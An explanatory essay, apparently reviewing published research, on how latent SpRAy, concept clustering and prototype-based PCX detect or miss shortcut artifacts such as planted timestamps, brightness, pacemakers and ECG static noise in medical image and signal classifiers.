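Outlier search needs a gap between the suspicious images and the rest. A mixture model can find suspicious images without one, because it is fitted to every image in the class and its components may touch or overlap. Any large group with its own pattern of relevances is likely to receive a prototype, and the auditor will then see the group's images even if they aren't separated from the others on a map.

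Dreyer and colleagues demonstrate this with the ImageNet class "carton". When they described the class with a single prototype, its most relevant neuron responded to the grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. The watermark was part of the model's normal behaviour for cartons, so it would not be expected to show up as an outlier. A smaller group of images, of cats inside cartons, did differ from the prototype. When they used more prototypes, one of them represented these cat images.

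The carton class also shows that a common artifact can appear in a single prototype or in the neuron ranking for the whole class. If only some of the images contain the artifact, they may fall under one prototype. When nearly all of them do, they don't form a separate group, but the artifact's neuron can still rank high for the class as a whole. An auditor should therefore check the lists of neurons as well as the images.

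The trade-off is that PCX provides weaker evidence. A mixture model with eight components returns eight prototypes even if the data form one smooth cloud, so a prototype does not prove that the model has a distinct sub-strategy. Many prototypes will also be harmless, such as the separate ones Dreyer and colleagues found for white, brown and black hens, and for polar bears on ice and in water.

### Choices left to the auditor

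The number of prototypes has the most direct effect on what an auditor sees. In the timestamp example, a single prototype for the whole class would give tissue a relevance of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 and the timestamp a relevance of 0.9 × 0.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Most people would overlook a neuron with 6% of the relevance, but with two prototypes, the timestamp neuron has 60% of the relevance in one of them.

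When Dreyer and colleagues repeatedly fitted prototypes to different subsets of the data, the prototypes became less reproducible as their number rose, but images were assigned to the right sub-strategy more often. There is no rule yet for choosing the number, and they leave an automatic method to future work. Running the audit with several settings seems a sensible precaution.

Reproducibility alone is a poor guide to quality, however. Dreyer and colleagues also built prototypes from activations, and these were more reproducible than the ones from relevances, with similarities between runs of about 0.99 compared with 0.91 to 0.96. But they were much worse at telling sub-strategies apart. To measure this, the researchers took eight related ImageNet classes at a time, such as eight breeds of terrier, and treated each class as a known sub-strategy. Prototypes from relevances assigned 56% to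 71% of new images to the correct class, depending on the network, compared with 28% to 40% for prototypes from the largest activations and 12.5% for guessing. Different breeds are only a stand-in for different routes to one diagnosis, but the gap is large enough to justify using relevances.

In the same tests, layers closer to the output generally gave better results. Pahde and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of their VGG16 for the insertion tube and the third of four blocks in their ResNet50 for the timestamp.

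The method lets an auditor treat any set of directions in activation space as concepts. Dreyer and colleagues used single neurons for simplicity, and Pahde and colleagues also report their prototypes in terms of single neurons.

Dreyer and colleagues warn that the covariance matrices become unstable when there are few images, which could easily happen in an audit. After the third block, a ResNet50 has 1,024 channels, so each covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. HyperKvasir's training set has about 8,500 images across both classes, so fewer than 850 can contain the planted timestamp. But the matrices matter less for finding prototypes than for scoring new predictions. Replacing the mixture with k-means, which estimates only cluster centres, lowered the share of correctly assigned terriers and other animals by at most 4.4 percentage points.

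### The insertion tube

The three methods gave the following results on HyperKvasir:

| Artifact and model | Images (latent SpRAy) | Neurons (concept clustering) | Sub-strategies (PCX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | Coherent group, not an outlier | Coherent group, not an outlier | One prototype with images of the tube, but no listed neuron that responds to it |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | Clear outlier group | Coherent group | One prototype with images of the timestamp and two neurons that respond to it |
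| Timestamp, vision transformer | Not reported | Not reported | No prototype centred on the timestamp |

On the map of images without disease, those with an insertion tube lay near each other but within the main group. The neurons that respond to the tube were also close together but not clearly separated from other neurons. Someone looking only for isolated groups would have had no reason to examine either the images or the neurons.

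PCX made the tube easier to notice, because it appeared in all four images that represented one of the prototypes. The auditor should open more images before drawing a conclusion. If half the images in the class had a tube, four picked at random would all show one about 6% of the time, and this could happen in any of several prototypes.

None of the neurons listed for this prototype responded to the tube, which makes the result harder to interpret. The list may have been too short. If Pahde and colleagues followed the practice of showing two neurons per prototype, a tube neuron ranked third would not appear.

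Alternatively, the prototype may represent a type of view. Two of the nine findings in the "no disease" class are retroflexed views of the stomach and rectum, for which the doctor bends the tip of the endoscope back on itself. The insertion tube is then normally visible in the image, which probably explains why it is correlated with the absence of disease in this dataset. A model could recognise such a view by the shape of the stomach, in which case the tube would appear in every image of the prototype but contribute little to the prediction.

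The neurons from concept clustering show that the network detects the tube, but not how much it relies on it. Pahde and colleagues did not add tubes to other images or remove them, so they have no measurement of reliance on the tube to compare with the one for the timestamp. PCX has found a group of images worth investigating but has not confirmed a shortcut.

### The timestamp in the ResNet50

The planted timestamp is a firmer test. It follows an experiment in *From Hope to Safety* by Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, who stamped text onto ordinary photographs to imitate the dates that digital cameras add. A black stamp on a dark background hardly changed a model's activations, so even a planted artifact can vary in strength from image to image.

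The ResNet50 clearly relied on the timestamp. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 60% on the attacked test set, and 51% of the relevance in its heatmaps lay on the stamp. All three methods made the shortcut visible. Latent SpRAy put the stamped images into a clear outlier group. Concept clustering placed several neurons that respond to the stamp close together, including neurons 60, 499 and 910. PCX produced a prototype that focused on the timestamp, with high relevance for neurons 499 and 910.

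Two of the methods led to the same neurons, which is reassuring, but they are not independent because both start from latent relevances at the same layer of the same model. An error in the relevances would affect both methods in the same way.

Pahde and colleagues also name the timestamp as an example of a dominant artifact that may not appear as an outlier. This seems to contradict the SpRAy result, in which the stamped images did stand apart, but they are probably referring to neurons, not images. They describe the timestamp neurons only as a coherent set. This would also explain how an artifact in just 10% of a class can count as dominant, since many neurons may have learned to respond to it.

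SpRAy had already isolated the right images, so PCX was convenient but not necessary for an auditor of this model. PCX displayed the images and the responsible neurons together, which saved the auditor from matching a group on one map with a group on another.

According to one caption in the paper, the prototypes for both artifacts came from the "no disease" class. This can be right only for the insertion tube, because Pahde and colleagues added the timestamp only to disease images. They also say they used the "disease" class when they looked for the timestamp with the other two methods.

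### The transformer whose shortcut PCX missed

Of the three HyperKvasir models with a planted timestamp, the vision transformer depended on it most. Its false positive rate rose from 1% to 70% on the attacked test set. But PCX did not produce a prototype centred on the timestamp. The prototypes differed in clinically valid features, so an auditor who relied on them would have approved this model.

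(The paper's appendix calls the missed artifact brightness at this point, while the caption of the corresponding figure calls it a timestamp. The caption must be correct, because Pahde and colleagues planted brightness only in the chest X-rays.)

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them over many layers. It also carries an extra list of numbers, the class token, from which it computes its final answer. Pahde and colleagues applied PCX to the class token's relevances in the last layer.

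They caution that the neurons in this layer are difficult to interpret. In networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50, a function called ReLU replaces negative activations with zero. An activation of zero then means the neuron has not detected its feature, and a larger activation means it has detected more of it. The transformer has no such function before its last layer, so activations can be positive or negative. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for a polyp, −3 for a timestamp and 0 for neither. The size of its activation would then not show how much of a single concept is present, and the images with the highest activations would reveal its response to polyps but not to timestamps.

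Relevance removes part of this ambiguity. If only a linear step separates the layer from the output, a neuron's relevance for a class is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. With a weight of −0.5, an activation of −3 gives a relevance of 1.5, and an activation of 3 gives −1.5. The images with the highest relevance then show the side of the neuron that supports the class, which is what an auditor cares about. The auditor sees the other side only by also looking at the images with the lowest relevance.

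Mixed signs probably don't explain why PCX missed the timestamp. They make neurons hard to name, but PCX also shows the images that belong to each prototype, and anyone can recognise a timestamp in four images without knowing what any neuron does. The mixture model doesn't require positive numbers either, and can separate a cluster around −3 from one around 3 as easily as any other two. PCX also found the brightness artifact in a transformer of the same type, using the same layer, where the signs are just as mixed.

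There is also direct evidence that the layer contains the timestamp in a readable form. Pahde and colleagues ranked test images by the activation of a single neuron, the one that worked best on the validation data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the transformer's best neuron scored 0.95, close to the 0.97 of the best neuron in the third block of the ResNet50. A concept activation vector scored 0.99 in the transformer. The timestamp was about as easy to read from one neuron as brightness, the artifact that PCX found in the chest X-ray transformer, for which the best neuron scored 0.96.

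This evidence is limited because fitting such a vector or selecting such a neuron requires labelled examples of the timestamp. PCX uses no such labels and picks up whatever differs most between images, so it can miss a timestamp that is perfectly readable but accounts for only a small part of those differences.

The makeup of the class may explain the miss better. The disease class contains 14 findings, so a mixture with a handful of prototypes could use them all to separate polyps, colitis and the other findings. The stamped images would then be spread across several prototypes according to the disease they show. In the chest X-rays, the disease class has only one finding, an enlarged heart, so an artifact has more room to form its own group.

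This does not rule out heavy reliance on the timestamp. PCX describes disease images, where the timestamp and the medical evidence both raise the score for "disease". If the visible disease adds 5 to that score and the timestamp adds 2, the timestamp has only 29% of the relevance. In a healthy image, the tissue might contribute −1. The same timestamp would then bring the total to 1, which could turn a correct answer into a false alarm. The attacked test set measures this effect on healthy images, which the PCX analysis does not cover.

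Nobody has tested this explanation on the HyperKvasir transformer. A simple test would be to repeat PCX with more prototypes, or separately for polyps and for colitis. If a timestamp prototype then appeared, the original setting was too coarse. Pahde and colleagues report neither latent SpRAy nor concept clustering for this model, so a plain map of the images might have shown the stamped ones as a group.

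## Brightness and pacemakers in chest X-rays: opposite results from the same methods

CheXpert is a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Pahde and colleagues used the 28,878 images with pacemaker labels to train models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They then used latent SpRAy, concept clustering and PCX to look for two artifacts. The first, the pacemaker, is a small metal device with wires. It has a definite location and shape and appears mainly in patients with cardiomegaly. The second, an increase in brightness planted in 10% of the cardiomegaly images, has no definite location or shape.

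Concept clustering revealed the pacemaker shortcut but not the brightness shortcut, while PCX produced a clear prototype for brightness but not for the pacemaker.

### How much the models rely on each artifact

The models used the planted brightness. On the attacked test set, the VGG16's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% and the vision transformer's fell from 80% to 25%. The transformer's false positive rate rose from 12% to 97%.

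Unfamiliar input could explain some of this drop, but probably not most of it. Unfamiliar brightness could push predictions either way, whereas all three networks shifted towards the class with the planted brightness. Retraining provides further evidence. Pahde and colleagues fitted a CAV for brightness and continued training each model with a penalty for relying on that direction. Accuracy on the brightened images reached 82% for the VGG16 and 79% for the ResNet50, compared with 53% and 44% after extra training without the penalty. The brightened images therefore still contained enough information about the heart for these two networks to classify most of them correctly. The penalty hardly helped the transformer, whose accuracy rose only from 25% to 31%.

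The pacemaker result is less certain, because Pahde and colleagues did not build an attacked test set for it. Medical devices are useful cues for a model because doctors give them to people who are already ill. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this in a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The classifier scored 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

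In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) measured reliance on pacemakers directly. They edited the pacemaker out of an X-ray and compared a classifier's confidence in cardiomegaly before and after. Their method adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it step by step, while a pacemaker detector steers the result towards an image without a pacemaker. A mask limits the changes to a small region. The same procedure can add a pacemaker. Weng, Pegios and colleagues also created the pacemaker labels that Pahde and colleagues used.

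They tested ResNet-18 networks trained on three small sets of 1,395 images, with pacemakers in 100%, 75% or 50% of the cardiomegaly images.

| Cardiomegaly training images with a pacemaker | Change in confidence when a pacemaker is removed | Change in confidence when a pacemaker is added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |

In the 50% set, pacemakers were equally common with and without cardiomegaly, so they did not help with the diagnosis. This control row shows that the edit alone hardly changes the average confidence. But individual predictions moved by 0.12 on average, some up and some down, so a change in a single image is weak evidence of reliance.

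A network can therefore learn to use pacemakers, and how much it relies on them depends on how strongly they correlate with the disease in its training data. Pahde and colleagues trained their VGG16 on data with the natural correlation, which is probably much weaker than the correlation in the 100% set, so the network may rely on pacemakers only slightly.

### What each method showed

Pahde and colleagues used latent relevances throughout their audit of the cardiomegaly images. They report maps and prototypes for the VGG16 and the transformer, but none for the ResNet50.

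| Artifact and model | Images (latent SpRAy) | Neurons (concept clustering) | Sub-strategies (PCX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, VGG16 | Clear outlier group | Outlier group that responds to pacemakers | No clear prototype, but one relevant neuron |
| Brightness, VGG16 | Clear outlier group | No outliers | One prototype with bright images and two neurons that are hard to interpret |
| Brightness, vision transformer | Clear group | No outliers | One prototype with bright images and three relevant neurons |

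Latent SpRAy was the only method that worked in all three cases. Three maps are too few to show that it is generally better, especially since the researchers knew which images to highlight.

The maps come from the tenth convolutional layer of the VGG16 for the pacemaker and the twelfth for brightness. A caption in the paper swaps these layers for the PCX prototypes, probably by mistake. If the caption were correct, PCX and the other two methods would have examined different layers, which alone could explain why they disagree. But Pahde and colleagues used the twelfth-layer map to mark the neurons that PCX had picked out for brightness. A neuron's number identifies it only within one layer, so PCX must have used the twelfth layer too.

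### Why the pacemaker did not get its own prototype

None of PCX's prototypes clearly represented the pacemaker, because images with pacemakers appeared under several of them. But an auditor who also checked the neurons could have found the artifact, because neuron 436 had high relevance for most of the prototypes and appears to respond to artifacts such as pacemakers.

Neuron 436 may respond to medical devices in general. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) makes this plausible. The researchers had a model that handles both text and images distinguish normal from abnormal CheXpert images. One of the top concepts it used was "wiring", and the images that activated this concept most strongly contained pacemaker wires and EKG leads (the cables of a heart monitor). Many patients with cardiomegaly will have some such device, so if the VGG16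 also represents these devices as one concept, neuron 436 would contribute to most sub-strategies and have high relevance throughout, like the watermark neuron in the carton class.

This does not explain why SpRAy separated the pacemaker images so clearly. The size of the group may matter. Even a small group can stand apart on a map if its members are similar, but a mixture model with only a few components may fit the data better by splitting the many other images in the class, which leaves the small group inside a larger component. Fitting more prototypes would test this, as with the timestamp in the transformer.

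### Why concept clustering can miss a diffuse cue

The brightness result is harder to understand, because SpRAy and concept clustering start from the same table of latent relevances, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. If the rows for bright images differ clearly from the others, it seems that at least one neuron's column should too.

An invented audit of five cardiomegaly images and four neurons shows why this need not happen. Brightness lowers the relevance of neurons 1 and 3 and raises that of neurons 2 and 4, but none of the four specialises in brightness.

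| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Image B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Image C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Image D (bright) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Image E (bright) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The rows within each group are identical, and a normal row and a bright row have a cosine similarity of 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73. A map of the images would therefore show two groups, and a two-component mixture model would give each group its own prototype.

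In the columns, the neurons form two pairs. Neurons 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.99, as do neurons 2 and 4, while similarities between the pairs range from 0.61 to 0.81. Neither pair is an outlier, because each contains half the neurons, and no single neuron is an outlier, because each closely matches its partner.

The effect is stronger if brightness is rare, as in the planted data. With nine normal images and one bright one, the similarity between a normal and a bright image is still 0.73, but the lowest similarity between any two neurons rises from 0.61 to 0.78. By contrast, a dedicated pacemaker neuron with a relevance of 5 in one image out of ten and 0 in the rest would have a similarity of only 0.32 to any neuron with constant relevance. A rare cue is therefore easy to see in the columns if it has its own neuron, but not if it slightly changes many neurons.

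It makes sense that brightness would affect many neurons. A brighter image changes the input to every filter in the network's first layer, whereas a filter that responds to a thin wire can stay inactive over the rest of the chest. Brightness also varies by degree, while a pacemaker is normally either present or absent. Every X-ray has some brightness, so a neuron that responds to it will rarely have no relevance. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer and colleagues artificially brightened X-rays of hands and found that the CAV often matched the effect poorly in images that were already brighter than average, because the added brightness barely changed them.

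### Checking the explanation against single neurons

Pahde and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they ranked test images by a CAV and by the best single neuron, and comparing the two rankings provides an indirect check. Fong and Vedaldi point out in *Net2Vec* (2018) that a single neuron is a special case of a weighted combination, with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. If the brightness signal is spread over many neurons, the CAV should rank the images well and the best neuron should rank them badly.

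The measure is average precision. For each bright image, we calculate what share of the images ranked at or above it are bright, and then average these shares. If the only two bright images are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A ranking that places all the bright images above the others scores 1.

Guessing would score about the same as the share of bright images in the test set. The paper does not give this share directly, but the transformer's results allow an estimate. On the attacked test set, the transformer diagnosed cardiomegaly in almost every patient and was right for 25% of the images, so a little under a quarter of the patients must have cardiomegaly. If 10% of the images with cardiomegaly are bright, as in the training data, bright images make up about 2% of the test set, and guessing would score about 0.02.

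| Model | Layer | Average precision, CAV | Average precision, best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional layer 4 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| | Convolutional layer 7 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| | Convolutional layer 10 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| | Convolutional layer 13 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| ResNet50 | Block 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| | Block 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| | Block 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| | Block 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Vision transformer | Last layer | 1.00 | 0.77 |

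The VGG16 results fit the explanation well. A CAV finds the bright images almost perfectly in every layer tested, while the best neuron is barely better than guessing in layers 4 and 7 and still poor in layer 10. The best neuron for pacemakers scores 0.52 in layer 10.

Another invented calculation shows how a combination of neurons can distinguish bright images from normal ones much better than any single neuron. Suppose brightness raises the activation of each of 512 neurons by 0.2, and each neuron otherwise varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single neuron ranks a bright image above a normal one only 56% of the time. The sum of all the activations rises by 512 × 0.2 = 102, but its standard deviation is only √512 = 22.6. That is a shift of 4.5 standard deviations, so the sum ranks the two images correctly 99.9% of the time. Real neurons do not vary independently, but a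 small shift in the same direction across many neurons still adds up. Clustering the images benefits similarly, because it compares all the neurons at once.

Brightness was also detectable in much earlier layers of the VGG16 than pacemakers were. In layer 4, the CAV for brightness scores 0.97 and the one for pacemakers scores 0.16. The pacemaker score does not reach 0.87 until layer 10. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* describes the same pattern in earlier research, where uniform noise across an image emerged as a shortcut in the early layers and a red square emerged in the later ones. This pattern fits the idea that brightness affects many simple filters, whereas a network needs several layers to build a detector for an object.

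The link between these scores and the failure of concept clustering is an inference. The scores are computed from activations and the concept map from relevances, and a neuron can respond to brightness without contributing much to the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues also made the concept map from layer 12, for which they give no retrieval scores. The best neuron there probably scores between layer 10's 0.12 and layer 13's 0.47.

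The transformer complicates the explanation because brightness is fairly easy to read from its best neuron, which scores 0.77, yet concept clustering did not show an outlier. One possible reason is that a neuron can rank images well without standing apart from the others. For example, a neuron whose relevance is 3 in nine normal images and 4 in one bright image ranks the images perfectly. But its cosine similarity to a neuron with constant relevance is 0.995, so it would not stand apart on the map. Cosine distance gives little weight to a small rise on top of a large constant value. Subtracting each neuron's average relevance before comparing the columns would remove that constant, but Pahde and colleagues do not report trying this.

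In the ResNet50, the best neuron scores 0.92 after the third block. Concept clustering might therefore detect brightness in that network, although results from the transformer show that a readable neuron doesn't guarantee detection. The blind spot probably depends on the model and the layer as well as the artifact. Pahde and colleagues trained the VGG16 and the ResNet50 with different optimisation algorithms and report one model of each kind, so the difference between the networks could come from the architecture, the training method or chance.

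### Finding a neuron and recognising what it does

An auditor using a map of neurons may miss an artifact because its neurons do not stand apart from the others, or because the auditor finds the right neurons but cannot tell what they respond to. Both problems occurred with brightness in the VGG16.

No neurons stood apart on the map for brightness. Pahde and colleagues marked neurons 89 and 143 only because PCX had given them high relevance for the prototype with bright images. The neurons were still hard to interpret because the brightness was not apparent in the images for which they had the highest relevance, so an auditor could have examined these neurons and dismissed them.

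A ruler or a pacemaker is an object that people can recognise in a single image. To tell that an X-ray is unusually bright, they have to compare it with others, and ordinary X-rays vary in brightness too. PCX makes this comparison easier by placing typical images from several prototypes side by side. But Pahde and colleagues drew orange boxes around the bright images in their figure, so the figure does not show whether a reader would notice the brightness without being told.

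Some cues may be impossible to recognise by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can use image features that are not obvious to people. Images that share such a cue could form a separate group on a SpRAy map and still look like ordinary X-rays.

The two problems need different remedies. If no neuron stands apart, an auditor can cluster the images or use PCX, both of which worked for brightness. If a group stands apart but its images look ordinary, the auditor can compare them with the rest of the class on properties people cannot see, such as average pixel value, scanner and hospital. The auditor can also test a cue such as brightness directly by brightening some ordinary cardiomegaly images, recomputing their latent relevances, and checking whether they move into the suspicious group.

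## Static noise in heart recordings: an artifact too common to be an outlier

An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Six of its twelve leads come from the limbs (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and the other six from the chest (V1 to V6). A typical heartbeat appears as a small bump (the P-wave), a tall, narrow spike (the QRS complex, whose highest point is the R-peak) and a broader bump (the T-wave).

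Each recording in PTB-XL has twelve leads and lasts ten seconds. Pahde and colleagues took half of the recordings labelled left ventricular hypertrophy (LVH) and inserted a constant high value into the first second of lead II. This static noise, as they call it, covers only 1/120 of each altered recording.

The noise has little to do with the medical evidence for LVH. A thickened heart muscle produces taller R-peaks. One common rule, the Sokolow-Lyon index, adds the height of the R-peak in V5 to the depth of the dip that follows the R-peak in V1, and a sum above 3.5 millivolts suggests LVH. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on unaltered PTB-XL recordings and found that it relied most on the R-peaks in V5, V1 and V6 to recognise LVH.

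The noise is also somewhat artificial. Only two of the six limb leads are independent. If a machine calculates the other four from leads I and II, a fault in lead II will alter all four. The planted noise changes only lead II, so a network could recognise it by the mismatch between leads as well as by the high value.

### Why accuracy hardly fell

The classifier is a one-dimensional ResNet50, which slides its filters along the time axis instead of across an image. Adding the noise to every test recording lowered its accuracy only from 96% to 94% but raised the false positive rate for LVH from 0% to 43%.

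The accuracy is most likely an average over the 23 conditions, which Wagner and colleagues treat as separate yes-or-no questions. A high average is easy to achieve, because a program that always answered "no" would be right on 96% of the questions for a recording with one condition and 91% for a recording with two.

The small drop helps rule out general confusion from unfamiliar input. Allowing for rounding, average accuracy across the 23 conditions fell by at most 3 points, or 69 points in total. LVH accounts for roughly 40 of these, so the other 22 conditions lost less than 1.5 points on average. The noise mainly pushed the model towards LVH. The heatmaps are consistent with this, with 48% of the relevance in the first second, a tenth of the recording.

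A popular test of reliance, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), gave a much weaker signal. It measures how often a small step along the noise CAV would raise the model's score on recordings with the noise. A result near 50% suggests that the model doesn't rely on the concept. Here the result differed from 50% by only 6 points, compared with 17 to 33 points for the ResNet50 image classifiers with planted artifacts. When Pahde and colleagues removed the noise direction from the network's activations, the false positive rate fell to 2%, yet the TCAV difference grew to 10 points. TCAV ignores how much the score would change, which may be why it was a poor guide here.

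### What the three audits showed

Pahde and colleagues audited the LVH recordings using latent relevances from the end of the network. On the SpRAy map, the recordings with noise formed a coherent group, but the group lay within the bulk of the class. They suggest that the high share of affected recordings may explain why the group did not stand apart.

Concept clustering gave a clearer sign of the artifact. Neurons 125 and 180 stood apart from the others, and the recordings for which they had the highest relevance contained the noise in lead II.

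PCX, which describes a class by its sub-strategies, produced a prototype that focused on the noise and had high relevance for the same two neurons. The prototype covered 50% of the LVH test recordings, the same share that contained the noise. These were very likely the same recordings, given how clearly the prototype focused on the noise, but Pahde and colleagues don't report whether they were.

The main text of their paper warns that with concept clustering, dominant artifacts, including the static noise, "may not be clearly detected as *outlier* concepts", and recommends PCX for such cases. But the appendix, which contains the maps, describes an outlier group of neurons that clearly focus on the noise. The appendix is probably more reliable for this experiment because it identifies the neurons. The warning better fits the endoscopy timestamp, whose neurons the appendix describes only as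 a coherent set.

### How frequency changes what an audit can see

An invented example shows how an artifact can be ordinary among the recordings but unusual among the neurons. Suppose a network uses two neurons that respond to heartbeats and one that responds to noise, with these relevances:

| | Heart neuron 1 | Heart neuron 2 | Noise neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Noisy recording | 1 | 1 | 5 |

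Recordings of the same kind have a cosine distance of 0, and a clean and a noisy recording have a distance of 0.73. We can now vary the share of noisy recordings in a large class while keeping the relevances fixed:

| Share with noise | Average distance from a noisy recording to the class | Average distance from a clean recording to the class | Similarity of noise neuron to heart neurons | Noise neuron's average share of relevance |
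|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 36% |

When 5% of the recordings in a class contain static, a noisy recording is on average 19 times as far from the rest of the class as a clean one. At 20% it is four times as far, and at 50% the average distances are equal. A map would still show two groups at 50%, but they would be the same size, so an auditor who inspected only small, isolated groups would miss the noise.

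The noise neuron remains unlike the heart neurons even at 50%. A neuron is an outlier mainly when few other neurons behave like it, and there is still only one noise neuron. If the network used many neurons for the noise, they could form an ordinary group even if few recordings contained the noise, as may have happened with the timestamp.

PCX detects an artifact more easily when it is common. In the example, even a single prototype for the whole class would give the noise neuron 36% of the relevance when the artifact is most common, compared with 4% when it is rarest. A larger group of samples with the artifact is also more likely to get its own prototype.

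The experiments with planted artifacts follow this pattern at the level of samples. In Pahde and colleagues' SpRAy maps, artifacts in 10% or 20% of a class produced separate groups of images, but noise in 50% of the LVH class did not produce a separate group of recordings. The ECG experiment also used a different kind of data and a different network, so frequency may not be the only cause. Repeating it with noise in 5% and 20% of the LVH recordings would test the effect of frequency directly.

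A model does not necessarily depend more on an artifact that is more common. The microscope rim was in only 20% of the melanoma images, but adding it to images of other lesions raised the skin model's false positive rate to 85%, about twice the rate for the static noise.

### Time and leads instead of position

An ECG heatmap has a row for each lead and a column for each time step. A recording can start at any point in a heartbeat, and heart rates vary, so R-peaks fall in different columns for different patients. Two heatmaps that both highlight the R-peaks in V5 may barely overlap.

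The planted noise is always in the first second of lead II, so clustering the heatmaps might have revealed it easily, but Pahde and colleagues report only latent relevances for the ECG data. Latent relevances would also suit a real fault that could occur at any time, just as they suited rulers in different parts of an image. But a table of latent relevances doesn't show when the fault occurred or in which lead. The filters in the first layer combine all twelve leads, so later neurons don't correspond to any single lead. To find the time and lead, an auditor has to trace a neuron's relevance back to the recording.

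Wagner and colleagues solved the alignment problem by cutting out each beat, from 300 milliseconds before the R-peak to 500 milliseconds after it, and combining the beats' heatmaps. They used these heatmaps, from a network trained only to recognise heart attacks in general, to cluster recordings of patients with one of two kinds of heart attack, anterior or inferior. The clusters matched the two kinds for 90% of recordings, compared with 75% for clusters of the signals themselves and 61% for clusters of the network's internal features. Always guessing the more common kind would give 64%. These are best-case results, because the researchers used the true labels to choose the clustering settings.

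Aligning the beats would probably hide the static noise, though. At 60 beats per minute, the noise affects about one beat in ten. Averaging all the beats would dilute it, and taking the median would remove it almost completely. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only patterns that affect all beats equally.

Clustering moments in time avoids this loss. In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) collect a network's activations at each time step and group the time steps into 20 clusters with k-means, which lets them colour a recording by cluster. In a network trained on PTB-XL, the clusters largely followed the parts of the heartbeat. In one ten-second recording, the method marked the only three abnormal beats with a cluster associated with disturbed electrical conduction.

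Boubekki and colleagues came closest to finding an artifact in a second network, which estimated patients' ages. Two of its clusters contained only padding, the filler at the beginning and end of a recording. A one-second stretch of constant high value might well get its own cluster too, but they did not test planted artifacts. Like DORA, their method uses activations, so a noise cluster would not show that the noise affects the diagnosis.

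### How far to trust an ECG heatmap

SpRAy, PCX and relevance-based concept clustering all depend on relevances that reflect what the model does, which is harder to check in a signal than in a photograph of a ruler. To test this, Wagner and colleagues trained networks to estimate the height of the P-wave, R-peak or T-wave in each lead, then checked whether the heatmaps highlighted the wave being estimated. LRP, which Pahde and colleagues used in their audits, and two other common methods tended to give the most relevance to the R-peak even when the network was estimating another wave. Wagner and colleagues regard this result as a reason to doubt the heatmaps, although the network may have used the R-peak to locate the other waves.

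They also point out that the QRS complex usually contains the largest values in the signal. If LRP assigns more relevance to large values, it may exaggerate the relevance of static noise with a constant high value, making it easier to find than a fainter artifact. The 43% false positive rate doesn't depend on LRP, so this possible bias doesn't cast doubt on the shortcut.

Only saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes at each time step, assigned the most relevance to the right part of the heartbeat in all six tests. But in *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that saliency heatmaps still partly resembled the originals after the whole network had been randomised. Some of what these heatmaps show must therefore come from the ECG rather than from anything the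 model learned.

Arends and colleagues compared 12 heatmap methods, not including LRP, on networks trained with more than 870,000 ECGs. For most methods, heatmaps from networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.65. LVH was among the conditions with the least agreement. The audit of the static noise covers a single trained network. Clusters of latent relevances may not be as unstable as these heatmaps, but an auditor could train several networks and check whether the same group of recordings appears each time.

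### Reading a waveform

An auditor works out what a neuron in an ECG model responds to by looking at stretches of waveform instead of images. Static noise is easy to recognise because a raised signal in the first second looks nothing like a heartbeat. Mains hum and other recording faults can be harder to recognise, and an untrained reader may not know what a slightly wide QRS complex means.

Pahde and colleagues' PCX figure also makes the noise easier to notice. It shows six recordings for each prototype, but only in lead II, where they knew the noise to be. An auditor without that knowledge would have to look through all twelve leads.

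Even a clear difference between two groups of waveforms may reflect either a medical difference or how the recordings were labelled. Wagner and colleagues clustered recordings labelled as one type of heart attack and found a group with less severe signs, or none by modern standards. They reviewed ten recordings of women from this group in detail and concluded that doctors today would consider them normal variants. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2020), a benchmark study of PTB-XL, describes another label whose recordings formed two clusters, divided largely by whether they were also labelled "normal".

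Label errors can also look like model errors. Boubekki and colleagues describe a recording labelled normal for which the network predicted an abnormality in the later part of the heartbeat. A clinical review found signs of an earlier heart attack, so the label was wrong.

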